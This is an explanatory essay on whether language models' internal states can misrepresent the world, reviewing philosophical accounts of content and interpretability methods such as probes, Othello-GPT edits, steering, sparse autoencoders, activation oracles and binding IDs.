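In 1975, Hilary Putnam described a case in which inferential role does not seem to fix content even if we count every inference. On an imaginary planet called Twin Earth, the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, a woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth would have drawn all the same inferences about what they both called "water". Yet the woman on Earth was thinking about H₂O and her double about XYZ.

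*Externalism* is the view that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings or history. Tyler Burge argued that the surroundings include other people. A man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh is wrong, because doctors use "arthritis" only for a disease of the joints. If his community also used the word for pains like his, he could be exactly the same inside and be right. Most teleosemantic theories are externalist, because they make content depend on a history of selection.

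To apply this to the Rome model, suppose that it learned its mistake from training texts that were full of errors. Now imagine a twin planet where people wrote exactly the same texts, but the texts were true, because the tower they called "the Eiffel Tower" stood in a city they called "Rome". Developers there trained a model on those texts and got the same weights. If we brought the twin model here, both models would print "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". But if each model's state is about the tower that its training texts were about, our model's state is false and the twin's is true, even though their weights are identical. If externalism is correct, inspecting a model can't reveal which tower it is wrong about, just as it can't reveal where the tower is.

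What the two models have in common is their *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside them. One proposal treats it as a rule that gives a truth condition for each environment:

$$N(\text{Earth}) = \text{our Eiffel Tower is in our Rome}$$

$$N(\text{Twin Earth}) = \text{their Eiffel Tower is in their Rome}$$

Narrow content is useful for prediction, since both models will print the same words and recommend the same trains. But the rule *N* is not itself true or false, so we need something outside our model to explain why it is mistaken.

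### The world or the text?

The case of the two towers assumed that a language model's states can be about towers at all. Its training gives some reason to doubt this. Suppose the training text contains 100 sentences that begin "To the naked eye on the Moon, the Great Wall of China is", of which 70 continue with "visible" and 30 with "invisible". The Wall is invisible from there. If the model gives "visible" the probability *p* and "invisible" the rest, its average loss on the next word is

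$$L = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

The loss *L* is lowest when *p* is 0.7, at about 0.61. A model that put 99% of its probability on the truth would have a loss of about 3.23, so training would push it towards the popular falsehood. Is the resulting state mistaken about the Wall, or accurate about what people write?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to argue that activations in a model trained only to predict text represent which words tend to occur together, rather than the world. *Fine-tuning*, the later training that makes a model helpful and accurate, shifts what they represent towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in people's ratings of answers. On this account, the Great Wall state was accurate before fine-tuning, and may still be accurate afterwards if enough people share the misconception.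 The paper does not conclude that models understand nothing, because it denies that understanding requires states directed at the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the opposite view in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They think a state can refer to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if selection preserved the state because it carries that information. The information can be indirect, so a model can learn about dogs from text by people who have met dogs, just as people learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and instruments. Fine-tuning can provide the selection. If developers reward accurate answers, fine-tuning preserves states because they help the model say true things, and what is true depends on the world. On this view, the Great Wall state is an error if it belongs to a set of states that training preserved for getting such facts right.

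They also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text might sometimes be enough. Their best example is a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game, which may learn to track the pieces because this helps it predict the next move. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about physics textbooks, which are easier to predict if you know some physics. A model trained to predict both astronauts' memoirs and trivia books might do best by tracking both what is visible from the Moon and who is likely to get it wrong. Concluding that its states are all about text because training rewards predicting text would be the redescription fallacy. The same reasoning would imply that a frog's visual states are about its offspring because natural selection rewards reproduction.

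The argument from fine-tuning is more open to challenge. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) replies that models get their connection to the world from the people who rate their answers. He thinks teleosemantics became credible as an account of creatures that had to find food and escape danger, and that it stops being convincing when the selection is for good language. If the raters believe the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, they will reward the model for saying so, and training will preserve the internal state behind that answer because it matches their opinion.

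That is a good reason to doubt that fine-tuning always selects for truth. But a schoolchild whose teacher marks "visible" as correct also acquires a belief that matches someone's opinion, and we say she is wrong about the Wall rather than right about her teacher's opinion. Cojocariu could answer that the child dealt with walls and distances before she could talk, whereas the model started with words.

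When the raters are right, as they are about most things, a state that matches their beliefs also matches the facts. Dretske discussed the same sort of ambiguity in bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide the bacteria down towards the oxygen-free mud they need. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, they swim up and die. We could say that they misrepresented where the mud was, or that they correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske concluded that a creature represents the more distant thing, such as the mud, only if it can keep learning new ways of detecting it. Philosophers dispute whether this solves the problem, but it suggests a useful way to compare AI systems. A chatbot that can only match its raters is rather like the bacteria. One that can learn to check a claim by calculating, searching or examining a photograph more plausibly represents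 the Wall itself.

Developers also fine-tune some models with automatic checks, such as running a program to see whether it works. States survive this training because the programs worked, whatever anyone believed about them. So a single model might have some states about the world and others about what people say.

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, considers the model as a whole, as we might consider a map. If the model completes "Venus is a" with "planet", he thinks the output represents an English word and not a kind of astronomical object. The model, in his view, represents a class of texts that its makers consider appropriate. Someone who relies on it for facts about Venus is misusing it. A tourist who uses a map of Lisbon in Brussels is likewise misusing the map, which isn't wrong about Brussels, since it doesn't represent that city.

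One of Ruyant's reasons is that many tokens are only pieces of words, which don't stand for anything in the world. This reason is weak, because the letters of "Venus" don't stand for parts of Venus, yet the word stands for Venus. His view also depends on what a model's makers count as appropriate. If they accept only true answers to factual questions, a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome misrepresents the class of appropriate texts by getting the tower's location wrong.

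### A mistaken model or a mistaken measurement?

Researchers in *interpretability*, who study what happens inside neural networks, face the disjunction problem in practice. Wentworth and Petersen point out that many of their methods look for a pattern of activations that occurs if and only if, say, a horse is involved. A network that sometimes mistakes cows for horses may have no such pattern. Even if researchers found its real horse state, the state might seem to have several unrelated meanings, when it has one and is sometimes wrong. Wentworth and Petersen suggest asking what training optimized a state to do, as well as what it does now. Wentworth isn't sure this is the right approach, but thinks it at least addresses error, which correlation alone does not.

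One reader replied that we should look at the predictions a state leads to. If the horse state makes an observer confident that a flashlight will reveal a horse, and the light reveals a cow, the observer was wrong. If the observer thinks brown fur and black and white patches are equally likely, perhaps the state means "horse or cow at night". This test is practical, and because it doesn't require any history, it would also detect a mistake by the network that came from a random number generator.

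But a prediction has to be about something too. We can compare the pixels a network predicts with the pixels it receives without interpreting anything, but this only gives us an error about pixels. We can likewise compare a language model's predicted tokens with the actual ones. By that standard the Great Wall state is doing well, and will keep doing well as long as people repeat the misconception. To count it as a failure, we have to treat it as a prediction about what an astronaut would see, and then explain why it is about that. Petersen makes a similar point about a model that outputs the claim that the earth is flat, which is wrong by our standards but may just be good text prediction by the model's own.

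Another reader distinguished misrepresentation from *mismeasurement*. Suppose researchers use a tool that splits activations into simpler features, and the feature they labelled "cat" also responds to raccoons. The model may be mistaking raccoons for cats, or the tool may have isolated a feature that differs slightly from the model's own cat detector. Even if the detector does confuse the two animals, later layers may correct the error before it affects the answer.

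Individual states might not have tidy meanings. A third reader remarked that a network could recognize objects perfectly with parts that each respond to "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. For example, one state might fire for horses and some cows at night, and another for those same cows and submarines. If a later layer produced the label "horse" only when the first state fired without the second, the six firings would cause no wrong labels, and we would have little reason to call them errors. Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the possibility that a model's contents don't match human concepts, in which case neither "horse" nor "horse or cow at night" would quite describe the state's content.

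A researcher who only counted firings would get 98 horses and 6 cows whether the network had misidentified the cows, the state meant "horse or cow", or the tool was slightly inaccurate. To tell these explanations apart, she would have to change the state and see how that affected the later layers.

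## How do researchers find a representation in a network and say what it stands for?

Suppose a network that judges whether English sentences are grammatical rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". The sentence is fine, and a researcher suspects that the network took "waltzes" for a verb. To check, she has to find a state that stands for the word's part of speech and show that this state was wrong. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses this example to introduce three requirements for saying that a state represents a property:

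1. The state carries information about the property.
2. The network uses that information to perform its task.
3. The state can misrepresent the property.

Machine learning researchers often call any pattern of activations a representation. *Use and usability* (2026) notes that some philosophers reserve the word for states that a system uses in its behaviour.

Harding takes the vehicle of a representation to be the whole range of activations that a part of the network produces across a task's inputs. A single list of activation values carries information only relative to a way of decoding it, much as we learn nothing from one flag on a ship unless we know which other flags the crew might have raised.

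Yetman objects that under these requirements what a state represents depends on the task, which makes the account less general. We would like to say that a state of the Rome model is about the Eiffel Tower whether the model is answering questions or planning routes. Harding accepts the restriction because it lets her set aside the dispute over whether a language model's states are about the world. Yetman also repeats his objection to tying representation to success, this time against Harding. He may be right about representation in general, but a state that could not be false can't explain a false belief.

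### Probes

The usual way to look for information is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property off activations. If $h$ is the list of activations at some point in the network, a *linear* probe computes

$$g(h) = \text{softmax}(Wh)$$

The matrix $W$ holds the probe's weights. Multiplying it by $h$ gives a score for each label, such as "noun" or "verb", and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers run the network on many labelled sentences and adjust $W$, but not the network's own weights, until the probe gives the right labels high probabilities. They then test the probe on sentences they did not use to train it.

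The probe's average loss $L$ on the test sentences sets a lower limit on how much information the activations carry about the label $Z$:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \geq H(Z) - L$$

Here $H(Z)$ is our uncertainty about the label before we look at the activations, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty. If a probe then has an average loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the label.

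This makes the first requirement fairly easy to meet. Activations preserve nearly everything about the input, so a flexible enough probe could compute the part of speech even if the network never did. One safeguard is the *control task*, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. For example, "waltzes" might be labeled 2 and "table" 1. Because these labels follow no pattern, a probe can learn them only by memorizing them. If a probe design does well on the control task, its success with real parts of speech is weaker evidence about the network.

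A probe that passes this test still meets only the first requirement, since the network may never use the information that the probe reads. It is also poorly suited to finding the network's mistakes, because researchers normally train probes on correct labels. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the true locations of landmarks, including the Eiffel Tower. A flexible probe could learn to output "Paris" for whatever state the tower produces in the Rome model, which would hide the error she wanted to find. If she leaves the tower out of the training data and the probe outputs "Rome", the model may be wrong about the tower, or the probe may have misread a correct state.

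To find out whether a state is wrong, researchers need to know what the rest of the network does with it. Measuring the mutual information $I(Z;h)$ more precisely won't help because, as *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out, it provides no standard by which a state could be wrong.

### A board that nobody showed the network

The best-known attempt to find this out used the board game Othello. Two players, one playing black and the other white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

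Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million random but legal games. Its only task was to predict the next move. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move, and the researchers gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. The model had not simply memorized games, since the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

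They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer of the network, not much better than their error rate of about 27% in a network with random weights. Probes with one extra layer got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer. These more flexible probes still got about 26% wrong in the random network, where they should have done better if they had been working out the board from the moves by themselves.

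To test for use, Li and colleagues changed the board that the probe reported. They picked one square, say a white disc on E6, and adjusted the activations $x$ in small steps until the probe reported a black disc there:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(g(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $B'$ is the altered board, $L$ measures how far the probe's output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. Changing one layer was not enough. In an example they describe, the next layer restored the original disc, presumably because it still had access to unedited activations from earlier moves. So they repeated the edit at each layer from the middle of the network onwards.

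If ten moves were legal on the altered board, for example, the researchers took the network's ten most likely moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board. With the edit, the average fell to 0.12. For altered boards that no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

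### Why the edited board is a good model of a false state

After the edit, Othello-GPT resembles a player who has misremembered one disc. The moves so far put a white disc on E6, but the network's predictions fit a board with a black disc there. Researchers have unusually good grounds for calling this internal state false, because they can separately establish the actual board, the probe's output, and the moves the network predicts.

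The pattern of errors also helps to show what the representation stands for. Flipping one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, often on distant squares. After the edit, the network's predictions were nearly all correct for one particular wrong board, whereas mere damage would have produced bad predictions of all sorts. We can therefore predict the network's mistakes from the content "the disc on E6 is black." The unreachable boards strengthen this evidence. No legal game leads to them, so the edit can't have worked by putting the network into the state that another legal game would have produced.

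Othello also avoids several difficulties that the tower example raises. The moves and the rules completely determine the position, so we don't need to ask, as we do with a tower, whether the network's states are about the thing itself or about what people write about it. A twin network on another planet would have the same position to track. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as ideally a *homomorphism*, a mapping that preserves structure. In those terms, the edited network still has a good map of a board, but not of the board that the moves produced.

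This evidence is limited because researchers introduced the error themselves, and Othello-GPT's own mistakes are harder to identify. When the probe misreads 1.7% of squares, we can't tell from that figure how many mistakes come from the network and how many from the probe. Harding proposes a test that could distinguish them. A state misrepresents a property if correcting the state, and changing nothing else, improves the output as expected.

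A version of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues trained on championship games would be a good model to try this on, because its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. Suppose the probe classifies a white disc as black, and the network predicts a move that would be legal only if the disc were black. If we change the state to "white" and the illegal prediction disappears, the network was wrong about the disc. If instead the network's predictions were already right and the change makes them worse, the probe probably misread a correct state. The test for "waltzes" is similar. If we correct the state that supposedly stands for the part of speech, the network should become more likely to accept the sentence.

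### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's code for the board was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe works very well if the labels are different. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). At their best layers, the probes achieved the following accuracy:

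| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. If +1 stands for black and −1 for white, the colour of the disc is

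$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe can only add up activations with fixed weights. If the network stores $m$ and $t$ separately, a linear probe can read either of them, but only a nonlinear probe can multiply them to get $c$.

With these labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding to the activations the direction that the probe had learned for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on a given square. When they flipped discs this way, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as with the earlier method. When they erased discs, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

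The labels "black" and "mine" both describe information that the network has, and we can translate one into the other if we know whose turn it is. "Mine" is probably the better label for the state because it matches a simple code that later layers respond to. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the ways the rest of the network might decode a state, so a probe that needs an extra multiplication is a less plausible stand-in when a simpler one works equally well.

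The choice of labels can also make a network look mistaken when it isn't. Nanda and colleagues counted black as "mine" on odd-numbered moves and white as "mine" on even-numbered ones. But an Othello player who has no legal move must pass, and after a pass this rule would give the wrong player. If the network had kept track of the turn correctly, the probe would make it look wrong about every disc on the board.

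Even a correctly labeled state may not explain a particular prediction. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when few squares are empty, the network can use shortcuts that don't require the full position. Yet editing the internal board state still changed its predictions in the endgame, with an average of only 0.112 errors. The network seems to have more than one way to compute legal moves, so a false board state might not affect some predictions, and a wrong move might have some other cause.

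### Patching and steering

Language models raise the same questions without giving us an exact board to check against. A common kind of intervention is *activation patching*, in which researchers run a model on two prompts and copy activations from one run into the other:

$$h(s) \leftarrow h(s')$$

Researchers can copy activations from a model's run on "The Colosseum is in" into its run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model normally answers "Paris" but now answers "Rome", the copied activations carry information that helps determine the city. Researchers use related methods to trace where a model stores a fact. They identify the representation by where in the network they copied the activations, and they label it by what differs between the prompts.

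These prompts differ in more than their cities, though, because one landmark is ancient and the other is made of iron. Harding sees a deeper problem with using patching to find errors, which is that it assumes the copied state is correct. To test whether the network wrongly represented "waltzes" as a verb, we might copy in a state from a sentence with the noun "dances", but the network may have made the same error there. Patching shows what the network does in a state produced by another sentence, when we want to know what it would have done if it had represented "waltzes" correctly.

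*Steering* adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activations, as Nanda and colleagues did with their boards:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A larger $\alpha$ pushes the activations further, but pushing them far outside their usual range can produce strange output for reasons unrelated to the label. The direction may also carry other information. Harding therefore requires that an intervention leave other properties roughly unchanged and have the effects we expect. Suppose a model completes "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If we remove its information about whether the subject is singular, the two verbs should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" 99% of the time, we have probably disturbed its information about tense instead.

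An intervention that has no effect is weaker evidence than one that has the predicted effect, because later layers may have undone the change, as they did in Othello-GPT, or a backup pathway may have produced the same answer. The predicted effect is evidence that the network uses the representation. If correcting a suspect state also removes an error, that is evidence of misrepresentation, though no experiment can check every other property the intervention might have changed.

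### Sparse autoencoders

So far, researchers have had to decide in advance what to look for. A survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), contrasts methods that start from labelled inputs or scored outputs with methods that find patterns first and label them afterwards. The best-known method that labels patterns afterwards is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list in which nearly every number is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

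$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number $f_i$ in the long list is called a *feature*, and $W_d$ gives it a direction in the original activations. The loss penalizes both active features and errors in rebuilding $h$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The idea is that a model has far more concepts than any layer has units, but uses only a few at a time, so a sparse description might separate concepts that overlap in the raw activations. Later versions enforce sparsity in other ways.

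The training objective determines the features but not their labels, so researchers usually look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and describe what those passages have in common, or ask another language model to do so. If the top twenty passages are all about horses, researchers label the feature "horse".

This brings back the disjunction problem. The strongest examples tend to be clear cases, and the cows may appear only among the weaker ones. A researcher who stops at the top twenty will count the cows as errors. Reading further may lead them to change the label to "horse or cow at night", which leaves no errors. Mismeasurement is also possible, because the autoencoder's loss does not measure truth or what later layers do with the activations. A feature can help rebuild the activations without affecting the answer, so researchers still need to steer with it or remove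 it to find out whether the model uses it.

Many researchers were enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders in 2023 and 2024, but tests in 2025 were disappointing. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) and found that an autoencoder's features gave no consistent advantage over ordinary methods. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes were better at recognizing unfamiliar kinds of harmful request, and it made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. These tests started from properties the researchers had already chosen, which favours probes. An autoencoder may still be useful for discovering what to look for.

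Researchers are still working on the method. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included preliminary work on a new variant. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) acknowledged that tools of this kind "don't speak for themselves", and introduced a method that describes activations in words.

### Reading words from activations

The final layer of a language model multiplies its activations by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for each token. An older technique, the *logit lens*, applies this matrix to earlier layers to see which words they already favour. It often gives nonsense in the early layers, where the model uses a different code. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with what they call the *Jacobian lens*:

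$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would, on average, change the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues took the average over a thousand prompts. The lens replaces all the later layers with $J_\ell$ and uses norm to rescale the result. It produces a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model say at some point, whether or not it is about to say them.

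One prompt that Gurnee and colleagues used was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has its own direction in the activations. When the researchers swapped only the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such a swap produced the new answer 70% of the time, or 54% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

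Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model first identified the animal and then determined how many legs it has, and it is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction simply contained some "6".

The lens has an advantage over a probe for finding false states because researchers don't have to supply the right answers. Its labels come from what the activations tend to make the model output. If a model represented the spider in a riddle as an ant, the lens could show "ant". Researchers could then apply Harding's test for misrepresentation by replacing the "ant" representation with the "spider" one and checking whether the answer improved.

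### Readable but unused

A state can have a clear label and still have no effect on some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model several tasks involving Spanish passages, and the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in each task. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

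This supports Harding's decision to relativize representation to a task, despite Yetman's objection. The state that represents the language when the model names an author apparently doesn't guide its next sentence. This also makes the edited model hard to describe, because it says the passage is in French and reasons accordingly, yet writes like someone who knows it's in Spanish. Like the person in Schwitzgebel's example who avows one thing and acts on another, the model doesn't clearly believe that the passage is in either language.

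The same experiments exposed a weakness in probes, which is that a direction can identify a concept reliably even though most of it has little effect on the task at hand. For 90 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens. They did this by averaging the activations from prompts that implied the concept and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They then split each direction into a part built from a few of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The part built from word directions accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they also prevented the remainder from affecting the word directions.

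The lens shows only concepts that correspond to a single token. Swaps involving number words worked poorly, perhaps because the model does some arithmetic elsewhere, or only because its states for small numbers don't line up with the words. The main results come from Anthropic's models, although *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download. The lens also produces a list of words, and a word such as "spider" is neither true nor false on its own. If the lens showed "tower", "Paris" and "Rome", we would not know which city the model represented as the tower's location.

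### Asking another model

Other methods describe activations in whole sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. A researcher could ask the oracle, "Where does this model place the Eiffel Tower?" The researcher chooses which activations to insert, and the oracle's training determines how it describes them. That training included question answering, classification, and predicting the text before or after a set of activations.

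A model's plain-English answers about activations are easy to understand but hard to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that such a model, called an oracle, may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from the text alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, the describing model could have got everything in its descriptions of activations from the original input.

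This problem is particularly serious for anyone looking for false beliefs. If an oracle reconstructs the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" from the Rome model's activations and completes them using its own knowledge of geography, it will answer "Paris" and miss the error. Using a fine-tuned copy of the Rome model as the oracle, which is how Karvonen and colleagues built theirs, doesn't solve the problem. The copy may well answer "Rome", but only because it contains the same error, and it might do so even if the activations carried nothing except the prompt.

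If an oracle never mentions Rome, the model may have no state that represents Rome, or the oracle may be unable to report it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in the activations from the oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, check descriptions in another way. They use one module to turn activations into text and a second to rebuild the activations from the text alone. A description that leaves out something important should make the activations harder to rebuild. However, a description could in principle pass this test by repeating the prompt, if the second module could work out what the model does with the prompt. The second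 module would then rebuild the Rome model's activations correctly from a description that doesn't mention Rome.

A better check would compare two models on the same prompt. Engineers could take a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, edit a copy so that it places the tower in Rome, and give the same oracle each model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in". An oracle that only reconstructed the prompt would give the same answer for both. If the oracle instead answered "Paris" for the original and "Rome" for the edited model, the difference must come from the activations. The engineers could then alter the activations that led the oracle to answer "Rome" and see whether the edited model began to direct tourists to Paris to see the tower.

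## Do networks represent whole propositions or only the concepts in them?

Suppose a language model reads that Greg lives in Italy and Carlos lives in Peru, and a researcher finds that the concepts "Greg", "Carlos", "Italy" and "Peru" are all active. She would find the same four concepts if the model had read that Greg lives in Peru and Carlos in Italy, so her list doesn't show who lives where, and nothing on it could be true or false. Russell's theory had a similar weakness, since Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio has the same terms as a belief that Cassio loves Desdemona.

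We can't reliably predict what an AI system might do from its active concepts alone. Chalmers points out that "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*.

The *binding problem* is the task of tracking which things go together. A network that failed at it could recognize every name and country in a passage and still be wrong about who lives where.

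### Beakers and chests

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) made an early attempt to read whole statements from activations. They used two language models, BART and T5, and two kinds of text. One was instructions to drain, pour and mix coloured liquids in beakers, and the other came from a text game in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. If the player takes a key from a chest that contains nothing else, the chest becomes empty, even if the text doesn't mention this.

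The researchers ran each statement about a situation, such as "the chest is empty", through the same model and trained a linear probe to compare the resulting activations with those for the objects in the passage. In the game, where the player might not have explored everything yet, the probe classified each statement as true, false or unknown. With T5, it got every fact about an object or pair of objects right 96.9% of the time, though always guessing the most common outcome already scored 81.8%. It got the entire situation right 53.8% of the time in the game and only 14.3% of the time with the beakers, compared with 9.7% and 0% for guessing that nothing had changed.

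They also edited T5's activations. One text described emptying the first beaker, and another described emptying the second. The researchers copied the second beaker's activations from the second text into T5's run on the first text, which should have made the model represent both beakers as empty. The next instruction T5 generated was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unedited runs.

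Li, Nye and Andreas acknowledged that they had not shown whether the models' mistaken outputs came from mistaken internal states. They also gave their probe each complete statement, so it could show whether the activations agreed with the statement but not how the network linked the parts of a fact.

### How a name and a country stay together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed a mechanism. Their main experiments used LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, and passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They suggested that the model attaches a kind of tag, a *binding ID*, to each name and each country. To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country whose tag matches his. If $E_k$ is a name and $A_k$ is the country that goes with it, their activations are

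$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(E_k) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(A_k) + b_A(k)$$

The $f$ terms identify the name or country, and the $b$ terms are the tags. A tag depends only on the pair's number $k$, counting from 0, so Alice and Greg would get the same tag if each belonged to the first pair in a passage.

If this is right, researchers should be able to change who lives where without changing any of the concepts. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two countries' tags by averaging over many passages, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They then swapped the tags:

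$$Z_{A_0} \leftarrow Z_{A_0} + \Delta_A, \qquad Z_{A_1} \leftarrow Z_{A_1} - \Delta_A, \qquad \Delta_A = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

They did the same for the names. The table shows how often the model's answers agreed with the passage, adjusted for the model's general preference for some answers.

| Edit | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
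| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of tags, which restores the original pairs, also restored the right answers. Adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

After a single swap, the model answers that Alice lives in Bangkok. Its activations still contain only concepts that the passage mentions, and the only error is in how they are combined. A list of concepts can't describe that error. Saying that the model represents Alice as living in the capital of Thailand describes it and also predicts the model's answer.

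The tagged activations come close to explicitly encoding the proposition that Alice lives in Thailand. They have a part for Alice and a part for Thailand, joined by matching tags that the model relies on when it answers. But the experiment didn't identify a part that stands for *living in* a place.

The tags are fairly general. In passages about three people, where chance was 33%, tags estimated from other passages of the same kind gave the right answer 88% of the time. Tags from a task about coloured shapes gave the right answer 71% of the time, but tags from a task based on biographies did so only 47% of the time. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model did not use binding IDs at all.

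A tag seems to record the order in which the passage introduced the pairs. It doesn't simply record where a word occurs, because swapping the names' positions in the text barely changed the answers. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports a subspace of the activations that encodes the order of introduction and affects which things the model binds together. According to *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), models find stated facts by order of mention, and the representations of later facts crowd together. Since Feng and Steinhardt had found that models confuse pairs whose tags are too similar, this crowding could explain how a model can recognize everyone in a long passage but mix up where they live.

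*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that retrieving a fact by its position becomes unreliable in the middle of a longer list, and that models supplement this method with two others. Asked where Carlos lives, a model may retrieve the country listed second, retrieve the country paired with "Carlos", or follow a direct pointer to "Peru". The balance depends on training. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), training on images made models rely less on position and more on matching the item in the question. Two models can therefore both represent Carlos as living in Peru but link the name and the country in different ways.

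### From activations to statements

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used binding to decode statements that nobody had supplied in advance. They studied a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters called Tulu 2. Each passage described where two people lived, what jobs they had and what they liked to eat, using fixed lists of names, countries, occupations and foods. A *propositional probe* works as follows:

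1. A small probe goes through the passage token by token and outputs a name, such as "Greg", or nothing.
2. Other probes do the same for countries, occupations and foods, and one of them outputs "Italy".
3. The procedure calculates how strongly the activations for "Italy" are bound to the activations for each name, and chooses the name with the highest score.
4. If that name is "Greg", it outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

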